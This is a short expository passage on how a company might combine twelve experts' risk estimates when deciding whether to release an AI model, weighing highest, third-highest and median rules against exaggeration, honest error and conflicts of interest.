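One objection to acting on high estimates is that it rewards exaggeration. If the release depends on the highest of twelve estimates, one person who believes the risk is 0.5% but wants a delay can block it by reporting 5%. Honest errors can also block it. If each person had an independent 10% chance of mistakenly giving an estimate above the limit, at least one of the twelve would do so about 72% of the time.

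A company can reduce both problems by acting on the third-highest estimate, which would exceed the limit by mistake only about 11% of the time. It could also take the median estimate for each role and act on the highest, so that at least two of the three outsiders would have to exaggerate to delay the release. But neither rule would stop them if all three had a stake in delay, so the company would have to ask for evidence and choose outsiders whose funding and reputation do not depend on finding danger.

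Central estimates can be manipulated too. If the company uses the median, seven staff who want a release can outvote five colleagues who see a serious danger. The choice between a central and an upper estimate therefore depends partly on which mistake would be worse. A short delay to a safe model costs money and postpones its benefits, whereas nobody can undo a catastrophe. A long delay can also lead to deaths if the model would have helped to treat disease, so an upper estimate is easiest to justify when the company will soon have better evidence.
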